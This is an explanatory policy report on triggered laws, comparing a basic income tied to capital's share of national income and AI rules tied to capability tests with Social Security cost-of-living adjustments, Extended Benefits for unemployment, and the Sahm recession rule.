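# Economic and Capability Triggers for AI Policy: Basic Income Tied to the Capital Share and Regulation Tied to What AI Can Do

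## What a triggered policy is and what its parts are

Social Security, the public pension system of the United States, pays benefits that rise with prices. Congress wrote the formula for the increase into law in 1972, so it does not vote on the increase each year. Every October, the Social Security Administration applies the formula to the latest price figures and announces the result. The increase for 2027 is 3.6 percent. According to the agency's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026), 76 million people will get it, and the average retirement benefit will go up by $75 a month.

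An arrangement like this is a triggered policy: one that a legislature adopts in advance and that takes effect, or changes in strength, only when a stated condition holds. Two ideas for dealing with artificial intelligence have the same form. One is a basic income, meaning a regular cash payment to everyone, that grows once the owners of capital receive more than a set part of the nation's income. The other is a body of safety rules that bind AI developers once their models can do some specified dangerous thing, such as guiding an untrained person through the making of a biological weapon. (Some developers have made voluntary promises of this kind, known as if-then commitments.)

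### The six parts

The pension formula has been in use for half a century. Its *indicator*, the measured quantity that the rest of the formula depends on, is a consumer price index called the CPI-W. This index tracks the prices paid by households that get most of their income from clerical work or hourly wages. These households make up about 30 percent of the population, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2025), and do not include couples living on their pensions. The index is therefore a *proxy*, an easily measured stand-in for the quantity of interest, which here is retired people's cost of living.

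The *threshold* is the value of the indicator at which the policy starts, stops or changes. For pensions it is now zero, so any measurable rise in the index brings an increase. The *response rule* determines what the policy does once the threshold is crossed. Pensions rise by the same percentage as the index. The Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* shows the calculation for 2026. The index averaged 308.729 in the third quarter of 2024 and 317.265 in the third quarter of 2025, a rise of 2.8 percent, so benefits went up by 2.8 percent.

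Until 1986, the threshold was 3 percent. Under that rule, pensioners would have received no increase in 2026 from the same price figures, but if prices had risen a little faster, they would have received the full 3 percent at once. A response rule is a *cliff* if it switches the whole policy on at one value, and a *ramp* if the response grows in proportion to how far the indicator has passed the threshold. When Congress dropped the 3 percent requirement, it removed the cliff from the pension formula and kept the ramp.

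A trigger also needs a source of money or legal authority, and somebody to certify that the indicator has crossed the threshold. Payroll taxes supply most of the money for Social Security. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal statistical agency for work and prices, publishes the index, and the Social Security Administration uses it to calculate the adjustment, but neither agency can choose the outcome.

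The last part is the condition for switching off. Under the pension formula, increases can stop but are never reversed. In the third quarter of 2009 the price index averaged 211.001, down from 215.495 a year earlier. The law does not allow benefits to go down, so they stayed the same. The 2008 figure remained the benchmark, and although prices rose in 2010, they were still below it. According to the Congressional Research Service, pensioners got no increase in January 2010 or January 2011, and then one of 3.6 percent in 2012, once the index had passed its old peak. A designer could instead choose a payment that shrinks when the indicator falls.

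The two AI cases need the same six parts. The entries below are illustrations, and every one of them is open to dispute.

| Part | Basic income tied to the capital share | AI rules tied to a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Capital's share of national income, from official statistics | Results of tests of how much a model helps an untrained person make a biological weapon |
| Threshold | 50 percent, for example | Substantially more help than the person could get from books and a search engine |
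| Response rule | Each point above 50 adds a fixed sum to everyone's monthly payment | The developer must have specified safeguards in place before release |
| Money or authority | A tax on capital income, or a public fund | A statute that lets a regulator block a release or impose fines |
| Certifying body | The national statistical office | A government testing institute or a licensed outside auditor |
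| Switching off | The payment shrinks as the share falls back | The regulator lifts the rule if new tests or defenses show that the danger has passed |

The basic income column is much like the pension. A statistical office already publishes the raw figures on a schedule, and the response can be a formula. The AI column is harder to fill. No official monthly series measures what AI models can do, so the certifying body has to choose tests, run them and decide what the results mean. The AI response rule also tends to create a cliff, because a duty to have safeguards usually either applies or doesn't. A law can soften this by adding duties in stages.

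In either case, people are protected only against what the indicator measures. This is also true of Social Security, because after someone retires, their benefit is adjusted only for prices. If AI made the economy grow much faster, the formula would work as Congress wrote it and pensions would keep their buying power, but they would fall further behind the incomes of working people. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, raise this possibility as a question about what the public would regard as fair.

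### How national income divides between labor and capital

National income is what a country's people and businesses earn from production in a year. Economists divide it into the *labor share*, which people receive for work as wages, salaries and benefits, and the *capital share*, which goes to owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. The two shares add up to 100 percent, so when the labor share falls by a percentage point, the capital share rises by the same amount.

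At the end of 1960, workers received about $6.62 of every ten dollars of income in American business outside farming, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 they received $5.27, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) gives $4.96 for the same quarter, using a different statistic that compares employees' pay with the income of the whole economy. A law that said only "the labor share" would leave room for disputes over which measure to use.

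Automation can lower labor's share of income without putting anybody out of work. Suppose a firm earns ten dollars, pays six to its staff and keeps four for its owners. It then buys software that lets the same staff produce twelve dollars' worth in the same hours. If their pay rises to $6.30, everyone has kept a job and had a raise, but the labor share has dropped from 60 percent to 52.5 percent. The share can also fall when workers change jobs. A company that used to pay translators may pay an AI company for the same work, while the translators find other jobs at lower wages. As many people are working as before, but more of the income goes to whoever owns the machines.

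Neither result is inevitable. If the firm's competitors buy the same software, they may cut their prices, and then much of the extra two dollars goes to customers. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) describes a speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made a similar point about the AI industry. He thinks a great deal depends on whether competition turns AI into "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" or a few companies and their investors keep most of the gains.

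Recent American figures fit a pattern in which income shifts from labor to capital while the amount of work holds steady. In the third quarter of 2026, nonfarm business output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent and hourly pay after inflation at 1.0 percent, while hours worked did not change, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures are weak evidence about AI, because most of the fall in labor's share came before current AI models. Reuters notes that the share stood between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century. Barr sees "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far. A basic income triggered at a low enough capital share would already be paying out, whether or not AI caused the shift.

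People can also lose out while the split between labor and capital income stays the same. Dynan and colleagues describe four scenarios for the next thirty years, without assigning odds to any of them. In the mildest, AI speeds up growth, nobody loses a job and all incomes rise in proportion. In the harshest, the number of workers ends up 6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. In the two scenarios in between, the richest fifth again receives all the additional income, but as pay and capital income in the old proportions. In one of these two, the number of workers also falls by 2 percent. A basic income tied to the capital share would respond only to the harshest scenario. Not responding is right in the mildest scenario, but in the middle two it may be a *miss*, which is when a trigger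 fails to fire although the feared event has happened. (A *false alarm* is when a trigger fires although the event has not happened.) Whether it is a miss depends on whether the payment is meant to compensate people for a shift toward capital or to protect them from hardship in general.

### Basic income, basic capital and automatic stabilizers

A *universal basic income*, or UBI, is a regular cash payment to every adult or resident, with no work requirement or means test. *Universal basic capital* gives each citizen a claim on capital income instead of a fixed cash payment. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes a version in which the government gives people their own assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies, and they live off the dividends. The government might limit their right to sell these assets. A *sovereign wealth fund* is similar,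 but the state owns the assets and passes on what they earn, as Alaska does.

Universal basic income (UBI) and universal basic capital differ in how much of a trigger they need. A UBI meant to follow the capital share needs a formula, a threshold and an official to apply them. Under universal basic capital, people own shares, so their dividends rise when companies pay out larger profits, and no statistical office has to certify anything. However, they are also exposed to bad years for the companies whose shares they hold.

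Trammell and Ho care more about control. They describe a common worry that a UBI depends on the state's continued willingness to support people whose work has lost most of its value, whereas shareholders can collect dividends and vote at company meetings without asking the state. They also give the counterargument, which has some force, that rich countries already make large and lasting transfers to groups whose labor employers do not value highly, above all the elderly.

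An *automatic stabilizer* is a tax or benefit that responds to a downturn without a new vote. Unemployment insurance is the standard example. When people lose their jobs they claim benefits, so public spending rises as private spending falls. Income tax also adjusts automatically, since people who earn less owe less. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Automatic Stabilizers* attributes the very large US budget deficit of 2020 to both these mechanisms and new measures the government chose to take.

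Most stabilizers have no threshold. A laid-off worker can claim benefits whether unemployment is at 4 percent or 10. The economists Blanchard and Summers distinguish a second kind, which they call "semiautomatic." These are particular tax or spending measures that start when, for example, the unemployment rate increases by more than a specified amount. Such a measure needs an indicator that legislators can write into a statute. The economist Claudia Sahm devised one that takes the average unemployment rate over three months and subtracts its lowest value in the previous twelve months. The threshold is half a percentage point, as Money and Banking's *The Case for Strengthening Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers* explains.

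A basic income tied to the capital share would be semiautomatic in this sense. But while a stabilizer can be expected to switch off within a few years, when the recession ends, a shift of income from labor to capital might never reverse. Whoever writes the formula therefore has to plan for a payment that continues indefinitely and may keep growing.

### Laws with a date and laws that leave a choice

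One of the two close alternatives to a trigger is a dated law, which takes effect on a day the legislature names. Automatic pension increases themselves started this way. Congress passed them in 1972, and they began in 1975. A date requires no measurement and leaves no room to argue about whether it has arrived. It suits changes that people mainly need time to prepare for, but if the timing of an event is unknown, the legislature has to predict it. AI rules due to start in 2030 could take effect years after the dangerous capability appears, or burden developers for years before it does.

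A discretionary law leaves the decision to somebody's judgment at the time. Congress raised pensions this way before 1975, passing a new law whenever it saw fit. It still raises veterans' disability compensation this way. The increase often matches the one for pensions, but Congress has to pass a law every year to grant it, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Veterans' pensions, a separate program, go up automatically.

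Medicare, the public health insurance program that mainly serves older Americans, has used both a rule and discretion to limit premium increases. Many members have their premium deducted from their Social Security benefit, and a standing rule reduces the premium if an increase in it would otherwise make the net benefit fall. Social Security benefits did not increase in 2016 and rose just 0.3 percent in 2017, so the rule automatically protected an estimated 70 percent of members. The other 30 percent depended on discretionary decisions. Congress passed a new law that gave them some relief for 2016. That relief did not extend to 2017, when the health secretary used existing legal powers to partly soften the increase.

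Whether a policy is triggered or discretionary often depends on how much the certifying body has to decide. A statute that names a published index and a number leaves it nothing to decide, while one that applies "when the director finds that a model poses a serious danger" is discretionary, even if it words the consequences firmly. A capability trigger for AI will probably fall between the two, because experts have to interpret the test results. The more the statute leaves to their judgment, the less the legislature has committed itself in advance.

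## Deciding whether to commit in advance

A legislature can deal with an economic shock from AI without passing a triggered policy. It can start new programs now, strengthen existing benefits, or wait and legislate once the facts are clearer. A trigger is worth having only if it does better than these alternatives. That depends on how likely the shock is, how fast it would come, and how much of the right response anyone can work out beforehand.

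### The case for a trigger

Forecasts of how AI will affect jobs differ widely. Dario Amodei, the CEO of the AI company Anthropic, has warned of 10 to 20 percent unemployment within five years. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected only 6 percent in 2030, even if AI progressed rapidly. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Hall, 2026) reports both figures. More debate may not resolve the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, notes that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

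A triggered policy lets people with different forecasts agree on what to do if a threshold is crossed. Someone who expects 6 percent unemployment and someone who expects 20 percent can both support a law that pays out when unemployment exceeds 10 percent. The optimist thinks the law will probably never cost much, and the pessimist thinks people will soon need it.

Committing in advance helps with disagreements about what will happen, but much less with disagreements about what the government should do in response. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a call to prepare for AI's economic effects, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days the call had nearly 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. But Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*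 (2026) calls the question of how society should respond "less settled." A statement can leave that question open, but a law with a trigger has to specify the response.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such rules well. They advise against treating measures of AI progress as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, and point out that AI systems have passed professional examinations and outgrown difficult tests without any dramatic change in policy. That history is weak evidence against triggers, since no law had attached a consequence to those milestones. Their better reason is that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They are more comfortable with triggers in labor policy, where officials can observe layoffs and wages directly. They also recommend a weaker kind of trigger that obliges officials to reconsider their plans, for example once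 AI can complete software projects that take several weeks. This would suit a legislature that can agree on a warning sign but can't yet agree how to respond to it.

Committing in advance also lets governments respond faster, because nobody has to wait for a vote if the law is already in place. Anton Korinek, one of the economists who organized the July statement, argues that societies had decades to adapt to each of the earlier technologies of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

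The vote is only one source of delay. During the pandemic, many American states ran unemployment insurance on outdated computer systems. They took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments, according to Anthropic's June 2026 economic policy framework. NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* adds that by the time emergency programs were paying out, organized criminals had worked out how to defraud them. Even if a trigger had fired on time, payments through the same systems would have been late. The administrative work therefore has to begin years before the trigger fires.

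A trigger also avoids large spending to address an event that may never happen. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Semafor that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, about half of the current federal budget. Bourne sees little point in debating such a program to solve "a labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen." A trigger answers his objection about timing, but $3.7 trillion a year will be just as hard to raise later unless the economy and the tax base have grown a great deal by then.

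### Is the bargain easier to strike early?

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who ran for Congress in 2026, has proposed an "AI dividend" that would begin when certain economic conditions hold. His *AI Is Moving Fast* compares it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. The comparison explains why an unlikely event can justify preparation, but it fits less well in two other respects. An insurer pays for one fire out of the premiums on thousands of houses that did not burn, while a nationwide loss of jobs would hit a great many people at once. The legislature that owed them the money could also change the terms after the job losses had begun, whereas a court will enforce a homeowner's insurance contract.

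Bores also thinks it will be far harder to demand a public stake in AI companies after they have captured the value than before. This is plausible, because a company that doesn't yet know whether it will be among the winners gives up little, on average, by promising to share extraordinary profits. Once it has the profits, it must hand over money to keep the promise, and it can use some of that money to lobby against sharing them.

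Hall also wants to use what may be a narrow window, but out of fear of a public backlash against AI. Hall thinks American voters are anxious about AI but have not yet turned against it, and that they will if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and the public blames AI. The figure, which Hall admits is speculative, rests on estimates that each extra point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about a point, so two points would have been enough to change the result in 2024. Politicians under that pressure would adopt whatever ideas were available, such as a ban on new data centers or on the use of AI in whole industries.

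Bores fears that after the shock companies will be too strong for the public to get a fair share, while Hall fears that voters will be too angry to choose good policies. These are nearly opposite predictions about who will have more power, but either would be a reason to settle terms early. Saunders replies in *AIPolitics 15* that a populist politics of AI has arrived even though large job losses have not, so the calm may already be ending.

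Hall's own reading of history complicates the case for early bargaining. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while sit-down strikes and Huey Long's populist movement threatened something more radical. In Hall's account, the people affected generally win such settlements by fighting for them. A bargain struck before displaced workers have organized may give them less than they could have won later, and they may not feel bound by it. Hall directs this argument at the AI companies' proposals for a new social contract, yet favors "self-activating triggers" that would commit those companies to share profits once unemployment reached a set level. The same objection would apply if the companies drafted the trigger themselves. An elected legislature would have more right to speak for future claimants, though it would still be guessing what they will want.

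Hall also claims that no major American economic policy of the modern era was in place before the disruption it was meant to address. That seems too strong. Congress created the Extended Benefits program in 1970, and the program has lengthened unemployment benefits in later downturns, though not always well.

### Measures that have to start now

Some measures are of little use if they start only when the trigger fires. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for every American, seeded with public money or with shares in AI companies, and says that they must start before any disruption is visible. The accounts need time to compound. At a return of 5 percent a year, $1,000 becomes about $2,650 after twenty years but only about $1,280 after five. Anthropic accepts that such accounts could not make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

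*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a different reason for acting early. In its model, a firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings on wages, but the workers it lays off spend less everywhere, so other firms bear most of the lost sales. Every firm has the same incentive, and together they automate so much that both workers and owners end up worse off. A basic income doesn't solve this because it doesn't change each firm's incentive to automate. In the model, the only policy that works is a tax on automation that makes each firm pay for the losses it causes other firms.

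If the model is right, a trigger that sends out checks only after mass layoffs eases the consequences without addressing the cause. But the result depends on AI displacing workers faster than they can find new work. If that doesn't happen, an automation tax introduced now would discourage useful investment. A legislature unsure of the premise could tie the tax to a trigger, with a threshold low enough that the tax starts while most of the jobs still exist.

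In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) proposes starting early with a small cash payment to everyone, financed by a tax on the digital sector. The government could raise the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy. Bourne calculates that paying every American $10 a month would cost about $37 billion a year. The program would give the government a working payment system and an up-to-date list of recipients before it needed them. Marinescu also proposes a separate, time-limited program to support people who have lost their jobs to AI.

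Acting now is better than waiting for a trigger when a measure would take longer to work than the indicator is likely to give warning. It is also better when the measure is worth having even if the trigger is never met. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls such measures "no-regret bets" and separates them from contingency plans. Training more nurses and electricians is a good candidate, since the United States is already short of both. Acting early is riskier when the right measure depends on what kind of shock arrives. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse, because they tie income more tightly to having a job.

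### Safety nets that don't mention AI

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for repairing unemployment insurance, which already exists in all fifty states, without tying it to AI. The article cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who suggested about a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists. Radiology has since become more popular than ever, so a special subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to a group that didn't need it.

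The radiologist example is a good argument against choosing in advance which workers to help, but a weaker one against triggers, since a payment conditional on radiologists losing their jobs would never have started. A better reason to avoid AI-specific programs is that it is hard to tell which job losses AI has caused. Brookings lists tariffs, oil prices and over-hiring during the pandemic among the other influences on layoffs, and notes that some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Unemployment insurance doesn't require workers to show that AI took their jobs, but under an AI-specific program, officials would have to investigate the cause of each layoff, and workers and employers would have a reason to blame AI whether or not it was responsible.

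Others nevertheless want a separate program for workers who lose their jobs to AI. OnLabor's *how trade displacement history can prepare for ai displacement now* starts from trade adjustment assistance, the American program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* proposes displacement insurance combining income support with retraining. The case for a separate program is strongest if jobs lost to AI don't return, because ordinary unemployment insurance assumes that people will find another job.

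A reader's reply to The Argument's article notes that unemployment insurance lasts about half a year, requires people to keep applying for work, and pays nothing to students who have never had a job. The reader says that if the government removed all three restrictions, it would have reinvented a universal basic income. Unemployment insurance also does nothing for a translator who has found other work at half the pay.

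A general safety net can have a trigger too, as Extended Benefits does, so the choice is partly about which measure should activate the trigger and who should qualify. A basic income tied to the capital share also wouldn't require recipients to prove that AI had harmed them. Repairing unemployment insurance is the better choice if people who lose their jobs because of AI find new ones within months. It would also help in recessions that have nothing to do with AI, so the money is unlikely to be wasted. It is a poor substitute for a trigger if AI lowers pay without causing layoffs, or leaves many people permanently without work.

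### Waiting for better information

Opponents of early commitment can point to how slowly earlier technologies spread. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) divides forecasters into the alarmed, the excited, and the patient. The alarmed expect AI to replace much office work within about a decade, the excited expect it to create more opportunities than it destroys, and the patient expect gradual change over several decades. The patient point out that factories took more than forty years to reorganize around electricity. If AI spreads at a similar pace, a legislature will have time to watch what happens and write a better law.

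Waiting is especially valuable for policies, such as retraining, whose details depend on how the disruption unfolds. Tawil cites research on an earlier American program whose benefits faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. A law passed today to retrain people in 2032 would have to name the skills now or settle very little by leaving the choice to someone later. Cash is easier to promise because displaced accountants and truck drivers can both use it.

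Getting the policy wrong also does harm. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that large companies can afford but startups can't, and research that never gets started. These losses are easy to underrate because nobody can count the inventions that did not happen. A trigger delays most of these losses until it fires, but the policy that then takes effect may be years out of date.

Waiting is risky because gradual change may suddenly speed up. Tawil suggests that patient observers could be right for some years, until a research breakthrough removed the obstacles and the fears of more alarmed observers abruptly came true. A legislature that had waited would then be writing its law during the crisis. Waiting is better than a trigger when a severe shock is very unlikely, or when the legislature could respond quickly and would know much more by then.

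### A worked example

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that acting now costs 1 unit and prevents all the harm from disruption. Disruption has a 20 percent chance of happening, and would cost 6 units if the country is unprepared or 2 if a trigger is in place. Preparing the trigger costs 0.1 units, and false alarms add an average of 0.08.

The expected cost of a choice is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability:

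- Acting now: 1
- Waiting: 0.2 × 6 = 1.2
- Trigger: 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.58

The trigger is the cheapest by a wide margin, provided that it survives. Suppose there is a probability *r* that a later legislature repeals it before it is needed, perhaps because the people who would have to pay have grown more powerful. Disruption would then cost 6 instead of 2, and the expected cost of the trigger becomes

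0.18 + 0.2 × [2(1 − *r*) + 6*r*] = 0.58 + 0.8*r*.

This exceeds 1, the cost of acting now, when *r*, the chance of repeal, is above 0.525. Acting now is then the better choice. A trigger that misses the event does the same damage as one that is repealed, because the help doesn't come in either case. If the chance of repeal is 30 percent and a surviving trigger has a 35 percent chance of missing the event, the combined chance of failure is about 55 percent, and acting now is slightly better.

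The answer also depends on the chance of disruption, which forecasters disagree about most. In the table, the risk of repeal is back at zero and only the chance of disruption varies.

| Chance of disruption | Act now | Wait | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 | **0.12** | 0.22 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.20 | **0.58** |
| 35% | 1.00 | 2.10 | **0.88** |
| 60% | **1.00** | 3.60 | 1.38 |

The trigger is the best choice when the chance of disruption is between 4.5 and 41 percent. People whose forecasts differ by a factor of eight could therefore agree on it, but someone who is nearly certain either way has good reason to refuse. The trigger's advantage is also easier to lose as disruption becomes more likely. At a 35 percent chance, acting now becomes the better choice once the risk of repeal exceeds about 9 percent.

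The example overstates the benefit of early action, which in reality would prevent only some of the harm and might be the wrong action. It also omits a benefit of waiting, which is that a legislature could write a better law with more information. Nor does it account for the existing safety net. If better unemployment insurance cut the cost of unprepared disruption from 6 to below 2.9, with everything else the same, waiting would cost less than adding a trigger.

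Average costs also don't show who bears them. A cost of 6 that falls on a few million families is worse than the same cost spread over everyone, and a country might reasonably pay extra to avoid it. The example also holds the chance of disruption fixed, although an automation tax of the kind Falk and Tsoukalas favor is supposed to reduce it.

The least realistic assumption is that a legislature must choose only one course. It could modernize its payment systems now, make large cash payments depend on a trigger, and wait to design retraining until it knows which jobs have gone.

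## What existing unemployment triggers show

The United States has had a triggered income program since 1970, when Congress created Extended Benefits. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. When unemployment in a state gets high enough, Extended Benefits adds another 13 or 20 weeks without a new vote. Even so, Congress has voted to temporarily expand unemployment benefits nine times in response to recessions, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. The paper attributes the permanent program's very limited role to flawed triggers.

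### How Extended Benefits switches on and off

The program uses two indicators. The *total unemployment rate* is the familiar one, the share of the labor force that is looking for work. The *insured unemployment rate* is the number of people claiming regular unemployment benefits, divided by the number of jobs that unemployment insurance covers. To smooth out noise, the program averages the total rate over three months and the insured rate over 13 weeks. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, in *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, list four ways for a state to qualify:

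| Indicator | Level required | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks | Compulsory for states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate | 5 percent | At least 120 percent of its average in the same period of the last two years | 13 | Yes |
| Insured rate | 6 percent | None | 13 | No |
| Total rate | 6.5 percent | At least 110 percent of its level in the same period of either of the last two years | 13 | No |
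| Total rate | 8 percent | At least 110 percent of its level in the same period of either of the last two years | 20 | No |

States normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks of benefits, which gives them a reason to turn down the optional triggers. Except from 2009 to 2013, when the federal government paid the full cost, no more than 11 states ever had the triggers based on the total unemployment rate.

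Extended Benefits ends in a state that no longer meets any of the conditions in its own law. Once the program turns on or off in a state, it stays that way for at least 13 weeks, so that it doesn't switch repeatedly around a threshold.

The comparison with earlier years, known as the *look-back*, limits the extra weeks to places where unemployment has recently risen, so people can lose them in the middle of a long slump. For example, a hypothetical state that relies on the two total-rate triggers might have 6 percent unemployment for years before the rate jumps to 10 percent and stays there.

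| Year | Unemployment rate | Rate needed to pass the look-back | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6.6% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 6.6% | 20 |
| 3 | 10% | 6.6% | 20 |
| 4 | 10% | 11% | 0 |

In year 3, the state can still compare itself with year 1. By year 4, both comparison years are as bad as the present one, so unemployment would have to reach 11 percent for the benefits to continue. Jobs are still as scarce, and more people have been out of work for a long time. After the 2007–09 recession, Congress temporarily let states look back three years, which would have given this state one more year of benefits.

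The insured rate has a different weakness, because it depends on how many people claim benefits. In 2018, only 28 percent of unemployed Americans received regular benefits. Among those whose unemployment was still short enough to qualify, the share ranged from 10.8 percent in North Carolina to 63.4 percent in New Jersey. The same wave of layoffs could therefore push New Jersey over the threshold and leave North Carolina well below it. A state that makes regular benefits harder to get also makes the extension harder to trigger. The Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* (1994) reported that triggers based on the total rate reached substantially more of the people who had run out of benefits.

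The insured rate also falls when people use up their regular benefits, whether or not they have found work.

### Three recessions

The 2001 recession was too mild to activate the triggers in all but a few states. The national insured unemployment rate peaked at 3.0 percent and the total unemployment rate at 6.3 percent. Congress passed an emergency program in 2002, after the recession was over, just as it had acted late in 1991.

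In the next recession, the national unemployment rate did not reach 6.5 percent until October 2008, ten months after the downturn began. Congress had started emergency benefits in July, and it later expanded them so that people in the worst-hit states could collect benefits for up to 99 weeks in total. Where both programs were running, people drew emergency benefits first, which makes Extended Benefits look less useful than it might have been on its own.

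Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese try to separate automatic increases in unemployment insurance spending from those that required new laws. Unemployment insurance paid out $98 billion more in 2009 than in 2007, and they calculate that at least $64 billion of the increase could have happened without any new law. Nearly three-quarters of that $64 billion came from people claiming ordinary benefits. The rest is probably an overestimate, because it counts states that had optional triggers in 2009, and some of those states adopted the triggers only after Congress offered to pay the full cost.

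Congress moved much faster in 2020. It created three temporary benefits on March 27, in the same month the recession began, and a fourth in December. But it gave them end dates instead of tying them to unemployment, and all four expired in early September 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2025). Extended Benefits should have supported workers after that, but it had already switched off in many states, although large numbers of workers still depended on it. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* attributes the shutoff to an earlier change in the trigger.

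### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm's recession rule avoids some of these delays because it responds to a rise in unemployment, whatever the starting level. The rule is met when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the past year. In April 2008, the average was 5.0 percent and its recent low was 4.5 percent, so the rule would have been met that month, half a year before national unemployment reached 6.5 percent.

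Sahm designed the rule to trigger payments to individuals. *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019) proposes that the government pay every adult the same amount when the rule is triggered, plus half as much for each dependent child. The payments would total 0.7 percent of GDP. In 2008, that would have been about $100 billion, or around $500 for a single adult.

The first payment is a cliff, but later ones follow a ramp. There is a second annual payment only if unemployment has risen by at least 2 points since the first. Once unemployment has peaked, the payments shrink as it falls. If it started at 5 percent, peaked at 10 and is now 9, the year's payment is

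(9 − 5 − 2) / (10 − 5 − 2) = 2/3

of the original amount. Payments stop when unemployment is within 2 points of where it started.

Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, find that the rule detected all nine American recessions between 1960 and 2022, an average of 2.1 months after they began, with no false alarms. This record partly reflects how the threshold was chosen. They explain that it is 0.5 because lower values would have produced false alarms in those years. Even with that threshold, the Richmond Fed counts June 2003 as a false alarm, because the indicator touched 0.5 when there was no recession.

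The rule does worse on data from other times and places. Sahm acknowledges a false alarm in 1959, though a recession followed six months later. Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data*, add false alarms in 1934 and 1947. They also found that the rule caught only 4 of 11 recessions in Japan, where unemployment moves much less. They then searched 95,832 combinations of unemployment and vacancy data and found some that caught all 11 without a false alarm. With so many candidates and so few recessions, a perfect score is weak evidence that a combination will detect the next recession.

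The rule's first difficult test after Sahm published it came in 2024. It had fired in March 2020, but the pandemic was already obvious by then. In July 2024, American unemployment rose to 4.3 percent and the indicator went from 0.43 to 0.53, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* (2026). Marketplace's *How reliable is the Sahm Rule as a recession indicator* (2024) reports that Sahm was on the radio when the figures came out and told listeners that the rule pointed to a recession "but Sahm says we're not."

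She was right. The rule doesn't distinguish between job losses and growth in the number of people looking for work as causes of rising unemployment, and in 2024 immigration had added many job seekers. Fortune (2024) quotes the economist Torsten Slok making this point, and Sahm agreed. Rounding also played a part. Michaillat and Saez calculate that with unrounded unemployment rates the July figure was only 0.49, but it reached 0.54 in August, so using unrounded rates would have delayed the false alarm by just a month.

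This mattered because several bills in Congress used the rule. *Democrats' Automatic Stimulus Proposals Undermine the Administration's "Strongest Economy" Claims* (2024), from the conservative think tank AEI, pointed out that the bills would have released recession aid while the White House was praising the economy. The payments Sahm herself proposed, at 0.7 percent of GDP, would have cost around $200 billion.

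Adding more data doesn't necessarily help. Michaillat and Saez built an indicator that rises only when unemployment goes up and job vacancies go down. On past data, it detected recessions faster than the Sahm rule and gave no false alarms back to 1929, but it too crossed its threshold in the spring of 2024. The San Francisco Fed's *Tracking Labor Market Stress* suggests checking what share of the labor force lives in states where unemployment is accelerating. In earlier recessions, that share was about 75 percent.

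Sahm's 2019 paper also includes a more cautious version, in which Congress sets the size of the payments and prepares the systems in advance, but waits until the rule is triggered to vote on whether to send the money. In 2024 that vote would have given Congress a chance to stop the payments. In a real recession it would delay the payments somewhat, and a divided Congress might not pass anything.

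### Automatic or ad hoc extensions

To repair Extended Benefits, Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese propose that the federal government pay its full cost, that Congress abolish the look-back, and that new triggers add more weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 9 and 10 percent. They would also add $50 to every recipient's weekly benefit while a state is on the program, and make regular benefits easier to get.

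To estimate the effects, they simulated how long people would stay unemployed in four kinds of recession. In one resembling 2007–09, the current program would pay out $15.7 billion a year. Abolishing the look-back would add $7.7 billion, the new triggers $3.1 billion and the extra $50 a week $17.6 billion. In a mild recession, the first two changes would add nothing, because most people find work, or at least stop looking for it, before they need the extra weeks. Even when unemployment peaked in the severe simulation, two-thirds of the unemployed had been out of work for less than 26 weeks. The extra $50 would reach people immediately, while extra weeks of benefits would help only those still unemployed much later.

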